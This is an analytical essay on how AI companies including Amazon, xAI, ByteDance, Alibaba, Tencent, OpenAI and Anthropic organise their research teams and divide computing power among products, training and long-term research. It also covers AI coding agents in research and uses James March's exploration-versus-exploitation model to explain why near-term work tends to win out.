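Amazon took a broad approach at first. In 2023 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, pushed the company to compete at the front of AI research and created an organisation called AGI under Rohit Prasad, who had long worked on the Alexa voice assistant. Mint's *Amazon layoffs*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes six new research groups and Nova, a family of models for text, images and video.

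In a December 2025 memo that Amazon published, Jassy announced Prasad's departure and put Peter DeSantis in charge of the AGI group. DeSantis had spent 27 years at the company and built much of its cloud business. He reports to Jassy and also runs chip design and quantum computing. Jassy cited "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure".

Ergo, the model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is a good example of what he meant. It has 1.1 trillion parameters (adjustable values), but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 55 billion of them for each token (a word or word-piece), according to Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. If each parameter takes one byte, the chips have to read about 55 gigabytes from memory to produce one token. Amazon reports a speed of more than 400 tokens per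 second. For a single user, that would mean reading roughly

55 GB × 400 = 22,000 GB per second.

The chips' memory therefore limits how fast a model answers at least as much as their arithmetic does. A chip designer can trade some arithmetic capacity for faster memory, and a model designer who knows the next chip can choose how many parameters to use per token to suit it. Amazon runs Ergo on its own Trainium3 chips and is testing a mode that adds a second chip with a very fast type of memory and reaches 2,200 tokens per second. A company that buys its chips from Nvidia can fit its models to the chips but has much less say over their design.

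The new reporting line can't have made Ergo much faster yet, because Trainium3 already existed when DeSantis took over the models. Chips take years to design, so the benefits should appear mostly in later ones.

Amazon also had a separate lab for agents. It set up AGI Lab in San Francisco in December 2024 to work on long-term bets, after hiring most of the founders of the start-up Adept. Mint's *Who is David Luan* reports that the lab unveiled Nova Act, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, in March 2025, so even Amazon's long-term lab had a product within a few months. Its head, David Luan, left in February 2026, saying he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. Amazon closed the lab in July and laid off other AGI staff. This shocked many, because AGI had its own grades and pay scale and its research jobs were among the most prized in the company.

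DeSantis also stopped developing most of the Nova models, including the image and video generators (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). He moved their engineers and computing power to Frontier Model Research, a team under the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel that Prasad's organisation had set up for longer-term work. Amazon has turned a long-term research group into its core training team, whereas Meta kept FAIR and built a new team beside it. Abbeel's researchers got far more resources than FAIR's, but presumably lost much of their freedom to work on anything other than the next model.

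Ergo is presumably the model they were building. Amazon lets anyone download Ergo's weights, modify them and use them commercially, subject to an acceptable use policy. Customers can also rent the model through Amazon's cloud for $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. On Amazon's own programming test, Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, but scored below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

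Amazon can give away Ergo's weights because many of the people who use the model will still want to rent computers to run it. This would be harder for a company that depended on selling access to its model. The release suggests that Amazon currently cares more about having a fast, cheap model that brings work to its cloud and chips than about having the most capable model, even though it calls the organisation AGI. It could still want both, since a team that can train Ergo is also better able to train a larger model.

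### xAI: research by product, then by training stage

xAI had little research to separate from its products in the first place. In February 2026, just after its merger with SpaceX, Musk divided it into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a software business run by AI agents. Arroyo (2026), in *Elon Musk restructures xAI's teams following co-founders' departure*, names a leader for each. None of the four areas was for research, and Musk told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration".

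Organising an AI company by product makes it easy to see who is late, but no product head is responsible for the underlying model, which has to be good for all the products to work well. By March Musk was writing that xAI "was not built right the first time" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk afirma que está reconstruyendo xAI "desde los cimientos"* (2026). All 11 of his co-founders had left by the end of June, including three of the four people he had put in charge in February.

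In April, Michael Nicolls, who ran engineering for SpaceX's Starlink satellites, became president of xAI and reorganised it by training stage. Mint's *Indian-origin engineers gain leadership roles as Musk's xAI undergoes major overhaul* describes separate heads for pre-training, for post-training and reinforcement learning, and for the tools and data pipelines both use. One product team covered Grok and Imagine. SpaceX staff took over data and computing infrastructure.

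Nicolls had a good reason to bring in engineers from outside AI. He wrote that xAI's chips performed at an "embarrassingly low" level in training. In a large run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection or a failed machine leaves the others waiting. If one company's chips do useful work 20 per cent of the time and another's 40 per cent, the first needs twice as many chips for the same run. People who have kept thousands of satellites working together may well be good at fixing this, even if they know little about language models.

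In June, Musk said that several dozen of the best engineers from Starlink and from Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, were spending most of their time on AI, and promised a new model "trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. JawaPos' *SpaceX Kerahkan Insinyur Starlink dan Starship untuk Percepat Grok* (2026) adds that engineers from Cursor, a programming start-up that SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion, were helping to build a new base model. A monthly schedule lets a team test many small changes, but someone with an idea that needs a year of work would have to keep it going through a dozen launches.

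SpaceX also supplies xAI's computing power to other AI companies. During 2025, xAI had used less than half the capacity of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to provide the whole of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, too little to pay for so many chips. Musk said at the time that Colossus 2 would be only for Grok and SpaceX's other AI tools, but SpaceX later rented part of it to Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-weight models (eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*).

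Experiments at xAI now compete with paying customers for chips. In August Musk renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, drawing on The New York Times, reports that he threatened to dismiss anyone who wasted chips and demanded that selected engineers explain their chip use every week. He told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*). Foundational research does badly by that measure because it earns nothing until someone builds it into a model, and much of it is never used in one.

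Product work has suffered too. In February Musk predicted that most AI computing would go to real-time video and that xAI would lead in it. In November the company laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of its image and video team, as The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported. By then the merged business had changed its name from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, for superintelligence. Musk had announced the change in October, after President Trump's September order on terminology (Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

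Nicolls told staff in November that they were falling behind Anthropic. The lack of a research group is at most part of the reason, since xAI also lost its founding scientists, changed its structure at least twice in three months and started years after its main rivals. But SpaceX's plan relies heavily on better engineering, which will help less if its rivals are ahead because of better methods.

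### ByteDance: Seed and Seed Edge

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has the clearest formal protection for long-term research among the five companies. Its model group, Seed, dates from 2023 and has about 1,000 people. A separate group, Flow, built the apps, including Doubao, China's most popular chatbot. A cloud division, Volcano Engine, sold the models to businesses.

In early 2025 ByteDance started Seed Edge, a programme for research on AGI that is "longer-term and more fundamental" than pre-training or improving the current model. Anue's *加速AI布局* (2025) describes a relaxed environment, long assessment cycles and separate computing power for the chosen projects. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, said that the company had recognised the importance of OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024 but had felt no urgency to reproduce it. DeepSeek, a much smaller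 Chinese lab, reproduced it first and became famous. ByteDance's delay resembles the lack of "pathfinding" that a Meta insider blamed for Llama 4.

Around the same time, Wu Yonghui joined from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on Gemini, to run Seed's basic research. Zhu Wenjia, who had run Seed until then, kept the work on applying the models. Both reported to Liang at first. Since October 2025 Zhu has reported to Wu.

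Wu talked to more than 100 of Seed's main researchers and found that its small groups did not work together well, according to Leiphone's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*. He divided the research into three levels: Edge for long-term exploration, Focus for the next generation of models, and Base for training and delivering the current one. He also made teams share data and code. Some teams that used to meet every three months began reporting monthly.

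An Edge researcher should find it easier to get computing power than many at OpenAI did. A long assessment cycle also lets someone spend a year on an idea without turning it into a paper or a product halfway through. But this protection depends on Wu's willingness to maintain it, and he is also responsible for the next model. In late 2025 that model's training became unstable, and several teams spent about three months fixing it. It isn't public whether they borrowed people from Edge, or how much computing power Edge has.

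Leiphone's account of the video model Seedance 2.0 gives a more concrete example of how Seed makes a risky decision. Zeng Yan, a researcher who had joined ByteDance straight from university, wanted to train a model with at least 200 billion parameters, while some colleagues thought 100 billion was safer. Her plan would need at least twice the computation for the same training data. In a formal review of both plans, Wu and the head of visual research backed hers. The model attracted wide attention when it came out in February 2026. People are more likely to tell this story because the model succeeded, and the decision was only about a larger version of a known kind of model. Still, a junior researcher at Seed could evidently win support for a plan that needed much more computation than her more cautious colleagues wanted to use.

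ByteDance's language models have done less well. Liang told staff in August 2026 that the leading foreign companies had pulled further ahead, and that ByteDance would keep developing its own models and accept being behind for a while. ITHome's *字节跳动 CEO 梁汝波称坚持自研大语言模型、接受短期落后，回应豆包、飞书、火山引擎整合* (2026) also relays a report that Zhang Yiming, the company's founder, had ruled out distillation, a quick way to catch up by training a model on the outputs of a better one. His decision reportedly owed much to ByteDance's difficult relations with the US government over TikTok, so it is only partly evidence of scientific patience.

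That same month Seed formed four new departments: one for pre-training data, one for reinforcement learning, one for post-training models for office work and agents, and one, under Zhu, for post-training chat models (TMTPost's *字节Seed大重组*). A fifth, for safety and alignment, followed in October. In November ByteDance moved the engineers who run its models for cloud customers into Seed, though the sales staff stayed in Volcano Engine (DoNews' *字节组织架构新调整*). Seed has thus taken on more product work since it created Edge. This may make Edge more useful, as one of the few parts of Seed with no customers waiting for its work, but also harder to justify.

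ByteDance has had trouble keeping its researchers. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed in a year, equal to about 7 per cent of its current headcount, and investors have funded more than 30 start-ups by former ByteDance employees. The company responded with "Doubao shares", an internal form of equity for its AI staff. It raised the share price by 30 per cent between April and August 2026, according to The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent*. The shares may encourage researchers to stay for longer projects, but they also tie part of researchers' pay to a business that depends on a chatbot.

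### Alibaba and Tencent

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was artificial superintelligence. At the time, the lab that developed Alibaba's Qwen models belonged to the cloud division, while a different division ran the consumer apps.

Lin Junyang, the best-known leader of the Qwen team, left in March 2026. According to TMTPost's *AI人事变阵* (2026), which compares the three Chinese companies, Eddie Wu first kept Zhou Jingren in charge of the lab and formed a group to support its work on base models. Less than a month after Lin left, Wu put the lab, the cloud service that sells its models, and the Qwen app into a new division, Alibaba Token Hub, which he runs himself. In June he merged the model unit with another lab to form Token Foundry, which also reports directly to him.

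Alibaba describes the division's job as creating, delivering and applying tokens. The company has chips, a cloud, models, shops, payments and office software, and wants to earn money at each step from the chip to the finished task. But the cloud team wants revenue, the model team wants capable models and influence among open-source developers, and the app team wants users. The chief executive settles their disputes, so a researcher whose project loses has nobody higher to appeal to.

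Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist in June and now leads a new research institute. Alibaba has thus again separated exploratory research from model delivery, in the same year that Amazon closed its AGI Lab and Tencent its AI Lab. TMTPost regards Zhou's move as a division of labour rather than a demotion. The institute's access to computing power will matter more than Zhou's title, but Alibaba has said little about that access or about how it judges the institute's staff.

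At Tencent, which owns WeChat, several departments contributed data, algorithms and chips to the Hunyuan models, so when a model turned out badly it was hard to say who was responsible. In late 2025 Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as chief AI scientist in the office of its chief executive and president. It put him in charge of the language models and the systems for training them, reporting to Martin Lau, the president. In March 2026 Tencent closed its AI Lab after ten years and moved some of the staff to Hunyuan. In July it merged the language team with the team for images and other media under Yao.

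Hu Han, who had led work on image understanding, resigned shortly before the merger to start a company. Tencent replaced him with Tian Yonglong, another former OpenAI researcher, and has hired several engineers from Seed. The company seems better at replacing people than at maintaining a lab where they can do long-term research, although some of the old lab's projects may have survived in Yao's department.

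Yao does not control all of Tencent's models. The WeChat team trains its own, WeLM, and uses it for most requests to a new assistant called Xiaowei, passing some of the harder ones to DeepSeek's model. Tencent has long let internal teams compete and then backed the one that wins users. WeChat also has a financial reason to use its own model. If a billion people made three requests a day, each using 1,000 tokens at $1 per million, the answers would cost $3 million a day, or more than $1 billion a year, for a feature that WeChat can't easily charge for. WeChat needs a cheap model that works well with its services, while Yao's job is to build one that competes with the best. So the duplication may be worth paying for, at least until Hunyuan is cheap enough to do both jobs.

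This competition gives a product team more freedom than it would have at Alibaba, but it doesn't obviously help foundational research. Teams that win resources by attracting users have little reason to study something users won't notice for years.

### Strategy or a shortage of chips?

Many of these differences come from what each company sells. Amazon can give away Ergo because it rents out the computers that run it. Alibaba also sells cloud services, which gives it a reason to manage models and cloud together. ByteDance's separate departments for work and chat reflect two groups of customers, and Tencent trains two models largely because one of them has to serve WeChat's users for free. These choices would make sense even without a chip shortage, though a shortage makes cheap models more attractive.

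Neither cause explains centralisation as easily. xAI had far more chips than it could use, yet it closed projects and moved people to its main model just as Amazon did, so a shortage of chips alone doesn't explain why companies concentrated on one model. A large training run also needs coordinated people and data, and both companies were trying to catch up.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which probably explains part of the gap between Seed and the leading American labs. A company with fewer good chips can do fewer large training runs and has less room for failed ones, so a cautious choice like the 100-billion-parameter video model becomes more tempting. ByteDance is nonetheless discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter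 model plans* (2026).

Exame's *IA do TikTok ganha reforços para enfrentar a Tencent na China* (2026) reports that Seed's language models trail those of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the start-up behind Kimi. Export controls can't explain this gap, because those companies are also Chinese and are much smaller than ByteDance, which one brokerage estimated would spend 90 billion yuan on AI chips in 2025 alone. A more likely explanation is weak coordination between ByteDance's teams, which Wu Yonghui has spent much of his time addressing.

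A large supply of chips also doesn't guarantee computing power for long-term research. SpaceX's executives rented idle chips to competitors, while ByteDance's set aside part of a restricted supply for Seed Edge.

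## Who gets the computing power and the staff?

A project that needs a thousand chips for a month can't start until someone supplies them, even if managers have approved it. Jerry Tworek was a vice-president at OpenAI when he failed to get enough computing power for continual learning, while a much more junior researcher on a chosen project in ByteDance's Seed Edge may have chips set aside for the work. Microsoft had an AI division by 2024, but it trained MAI-1-preview, its large model of August 2025, on 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 of the same chips for GPT-4.5.

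The allocation can also change much faster than the organisation chart. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure computers. Over the next week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The number used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips for reinforcement learning. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting and could start them without reorganising a department.

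### Four uses for the same chips

Serving users, or inference, means running a finished model to answer people's requests. A company has to do this within seconds of each request, so it can't postpone the work. Final training runs produce the model versions that the company releases. Experiments for the next model are the trial runs before the final one and related jobs, such as generating artificial training text. Research with no release date covers the computing used for foundational research. The last two uses together make up experiment compute, and no large company seems to publish separate figures for them.

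Chips can mostly move between research and serving customers. Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its stock-market filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026) describes how the company shifts work among Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips. Until new chips arrive, giving customers more computing time therefore leaves less for experiments.

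The largest companies' total spending is a poor guide to how much computing power their researchers get. Witman reports that Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But Meta also needs chips to rank posts and advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

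### How companies decide

Companies must buy most of their computing capacity well before they know how much they will need. Anthropic orders it 12 to 18 months ahead. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that a company goes out of business if it buys too much and can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier if it buys too little.

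Outsiders know much less about how companies divide the capacity once they have it. At OpenAI, top executives grant researchers credits. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides, but in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher gave some idea of the company's culture. He said that in a doctorate you can follow a question because it is interesting, while at a frontier lab you weigh its cost against how useful the answer would be for improving Claude.

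That is a sensible test for a company to use, but research with no release date does badly on it because its benefit to the next Claude is usually small or very hard to estimate. Such research also does badly on Musk's measure of revenue per chip.

### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

The most detailed public spending breakdown for a leading lab covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It isn't clear how OpenAI separated training from research, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

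It then estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. Values near the middle of its ranges give

65,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $375 million.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated the cost of training the other models from the number of calculations involved. It put the final runs at about $500 million in all, or 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development. The other $4.5 billion went to trial runs, artificial data, basic research and models that OpenAI had not released.

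Most of the $4.5 billion might have gone to trial runs for GPT-4.5 and its successors, so these figures don't show that OpenAI spent nine-tenths of the total on long-term research. They are compatible both with Mark Chen's statement that foundational research gets most of OpenAI's computing power and with the complaint from some of his staff that it gets very little.

The estimate also has weaknesses. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024 and presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch also measured money rather than calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people fix bugs or wait for results, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer calculations than one spent on a final run.

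Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two much smaller Chinese companies. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of research and development computing at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's figure fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, all three used far more computing to work out what to train than they used for the final runs.

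### The newest figures

OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. These figures include salaries, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of serving customers, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. OpenAI still spent about 2.6 times as much on research and development as on serving customers in 2025, down from 2.9 times in 2024. For 2026, it has committed about $50 billion to computing power, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

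Anthropic's filing of October 2026 allows a closer comparison.

| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
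| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The second and third rows are estimates by Tom's Hardware. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute spending for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, more than in the entire first half of the year.

The fall in the serving share is surprising, because Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the two periods and the company says demand consistently exceeded its supply. A sharp rise in revenue per dollar of computing explains part of the fall. But Anthropic could presumably have sold more by taking chips from training and research, and it seems to have chosen not to.

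This is decent evidence that customers don't automatically come first, at least at a company whose investors expect better models. It is much weaker evidence about long-term research, because the $5.93 billion also includes training the next Claude and letting staff use the current one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets "closing the loop" (AI that improves AI) as the company's core business plan. If that is right, much of this spending is as commercial as serving customers but pays off later.

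### When demand jumps

In 2025, demand for ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services exceeded the company's forecasts. OpenAI had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Its inference costs quadrupled that year, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) fell from 40 to 33 per cent, against a target of 46. Anthropic also buys short-term capacity when it runs out. These purchases protect researchers' computing power as long as investors keep funding them and chips are available.

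If a company doesn't have enough computing power to meet demand from users, it must turn some away or take chips from other work. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 to serve users, 10 for final training runs, 50 for experiments on the next model and 10 for research with no release date. Demand from users then doubles, while total supply grows by a fifth to 120. Serving users now takes 30 more units, but the company has added only 20, so it is 10 short.

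Under one rule, the company serves all its users, then sets aside computing power for the next model, and gives long-term research whatever remains. Under the other, it still serves all its users but reserves a tenth of its total computing power for long-term research.

| Use | Before | Research gets the remainder | Research gets a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Final training runs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
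| Experiments for the next model | 50 | 50 | 38 |
| Research with no release date | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Under the remainder rule, long-term research loses all its computing power, even though the company has more chips than before and nobody has decided to end the research. Under the reserved tenth, its computing power grows slightly, but experiments for the next model shrink by 24 per cent. The head of model training would object to that, probably with good arguments about competitors, which is why Seed Edge's protection depends so much on Wu Yonghui.

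More efficient models would change the result. If engineers cut the computing power needed for each request by a third, the doubled demand would take 40 units rather than 60. The company could then serve everyone without taking computing power from the next model, and give long-term research 20 units, twice what it had before. So a team that makes models cheaper to run may do more for long-term research than a promise from the chief executive, if no other team takes the freed chips first.

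### Small teams and very large pay offers

The teams that run the largest training runs are much smaller than the divisions around them. Meta's TBD Lab had about 50 members in September 2025, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A year later it had roughly 100, in a division of several thousand. Zuckerberg said that everyone in the lab has to contribute, and that one person who doesn't can do much more harm there than elsewhere in the company. He also said he set the lab no deadlines because nobody knows how long research will take. The lack of deadlines suggests foundational research, but by the end of the year Meta's finance chief was telling Alexandr Wang that the next model had to be good.

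These small teams control a lot of money. A run like the one estimated above for GPT-4.5 uses about $3.1 million of computing power a day, or $31,000 for each person on a team of 100. A researcher who makes the run 10 per cent cheaper saves the company more than $37 million on that run alone. Pueyo (2026), in *The $100M Worker*, argues that pay packages above $100 million make sense. There is some support for this view, since $100 million over four years is $25 million a year, about 0.02 per cent of what Meta plans to invest in 2026.

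But a company can't easily tell in advance who will have the valuable idea, and it can't make that person stay. Ethan Knight left Meta's core team after less than a month and returned to OpenAI.

The offers made it more expensive for the older research groups to keep people. The highest pay went to researchers who had worked on leading models, which gave young scientists at FAIR a strong reason to work on those models instead of an unfashionable problem. FAIR's staff also had less job security, since Meta's October 2025 job cuts affected them but not TBD Lab. It is hard to say how many people left older labs because of money. Rishabh Agarwal, who joined Meta from Google DeepMind in April 2025 and left that summer, said only that he wanted "to take on a different kind of risk".

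Shares probably draw more people away than salaries do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* cites reports from October 2026 that Anthropic would probably be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it listed on the stock market. A long-established lab such as Google Research or Microsoft Research can't offer shares with the same chance of multiplying in value.

### AI agents as a fifth use

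During 2026 research staff also began using a lot of computing power to run AI agents that write code and manage experiments. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that the median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI's own cost is lower. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes a pace that can't last long, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply use by about 4,000.

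OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent for watching over training runs, but only 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for serving models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

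People still supply most of the important ideas, though AI now helps develop some of them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

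Agents also affect the split between people and chips. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. A manager who took those answers literally would move chips from experiments to agents, and might hire fewer people.

But faster staff also want to run more experiments. Suppose a project takes ten days of a researcher's work and ten days of waiting for experiments to run. If agents make the researcher's part four times faster, the project takes 12.5 days instead of 20. That is only 1.6 times faster, and waiting now takes up 80 per cent of the time. Even infinitely fast agents could at most double the project's speed. At that point, more chips would help far more than another colleague. OpenAI noted in September that computing power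 may become a more important limit as others ease. It also noted that experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, although it had more chips by then too.

Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day in 2026 as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, but its models were not improving eight times as fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff, and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The plausible range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop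 it. But Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks before publication, so outsiders can't check how soon a shortage of chips might slow development.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with the recent leap in Google's models, as Mathur reports. He may have had newer models in mind, but the October report deserves more weight because Google had measured its progress with an internal index. OpenAI's explanation of its own gains is closer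 to the October report. The company attributes the steep improvement in its pre-training during 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Better methods or more chips?

In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that better methods had contributed more than computing power to recent gains in what models can do. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if researchers need a lot of chips to find better methods.

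He gave a figure that makes this quite plausible. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Denain and Wu's method converts calculations into money as

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's top speed per second × fraction used × 3,600) × price per hour.

Doing 10²⁶ calculations on H100 chips would cost about $190 million, assuming each chip runs at 30 per cent of its top speed and costs $2 an hour. That is roughly 3 per cent of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The estimate is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, which could make the true share two or three times higher. Even so, a single final run was probably a small part of that spending.

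Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's older models shows how much a new method can be worth. He used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-4o scored 127, GPT-4.5 scored 137, and the reasoning model o1 scored 142.5, even though o1 predicted text no better than GPT-4o and clearly worse than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training that turned an existing model into o1 probably cost no more than a few tens of millions of dollars, against several hundred million for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published what it spent on the experiments that led to o1, including the failed ones. A research head would need to know that cost before asking for chips to look for the next such method.

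## Does long-term research survive close to products?

Foundational research seems to last inside companies that sell AI mainly when its results could improve the main model. Economists and management scholars have argued since the 1950s about where a company should put its research. Their evidence mostly favours giving long-term work its own people and budget but keeping it under the same senior executives as everything else. However, most of that evidence comes from older industries, such as newspapers and contact lenses, and some of it applies only loosely to AI labs.

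### Why near-term work tends to win

The best-known argument for protecting long-term research comes from the organisation theorist James March. His paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) distinguished exploitation, refining what an organisation already does, from exploration, searching for something new. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often benefit a different part of the organisation. A team that tunes a programming model may see a higher test score within a week. It also gets better at tuning, which makes further tuning more attractive, while a colleague working on a new network design may have nothing to show for two years. Even sensible, patient managers can keep funding whatever worked recently until their company is very good at a method that is worse than one it has hardly tried.

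March illustrated part of the argument with a simulation. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts, and the organisation has official beliefs of its own, which he called its code. In each period, people adopt the code's beliefs with some probability. The code in turn learns from whichever people know more than it does. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, the probability that it stays the same anyway is

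(1 − p₂)^k,

where p₂ is how readily the code learns, and k is the number of better-informed people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. Suppose that p₂ is 0.1 and twelve people know more than the code. If 11 of them disagree with it about some fact, k is 10, and the code changes in that period with a probability of about 65 per cent. If four of the 11 have already come round to the official view, k is only 2 and the probability falls to 19 per cent.

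The organisation therefore ended up knowing more, on average, when people adopted its official beliefs slowly. A mix of quick and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Until everyone's beliefs converged, most of the benefit of this mix came from the slow learners but went to the quick ones, so nobody had an obvious personal reason to learn slowly.

March's model leaves out budgets, chips and customers, so an AI company can't use it to decide how much to spend on exploration. But it describes a real risk for an industry in which researchers often move between a handful of labs, most of which work mainly on language models. Yann LeCun, who stayed at Meta for years while disagreeing with the industry's main approach, is a good example of a slow learner. He may be mistaken, and the slow learners in March's model are mistaken about many things too, but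 they are useful because they still hold a different view when the organisation is ready to learn from it.

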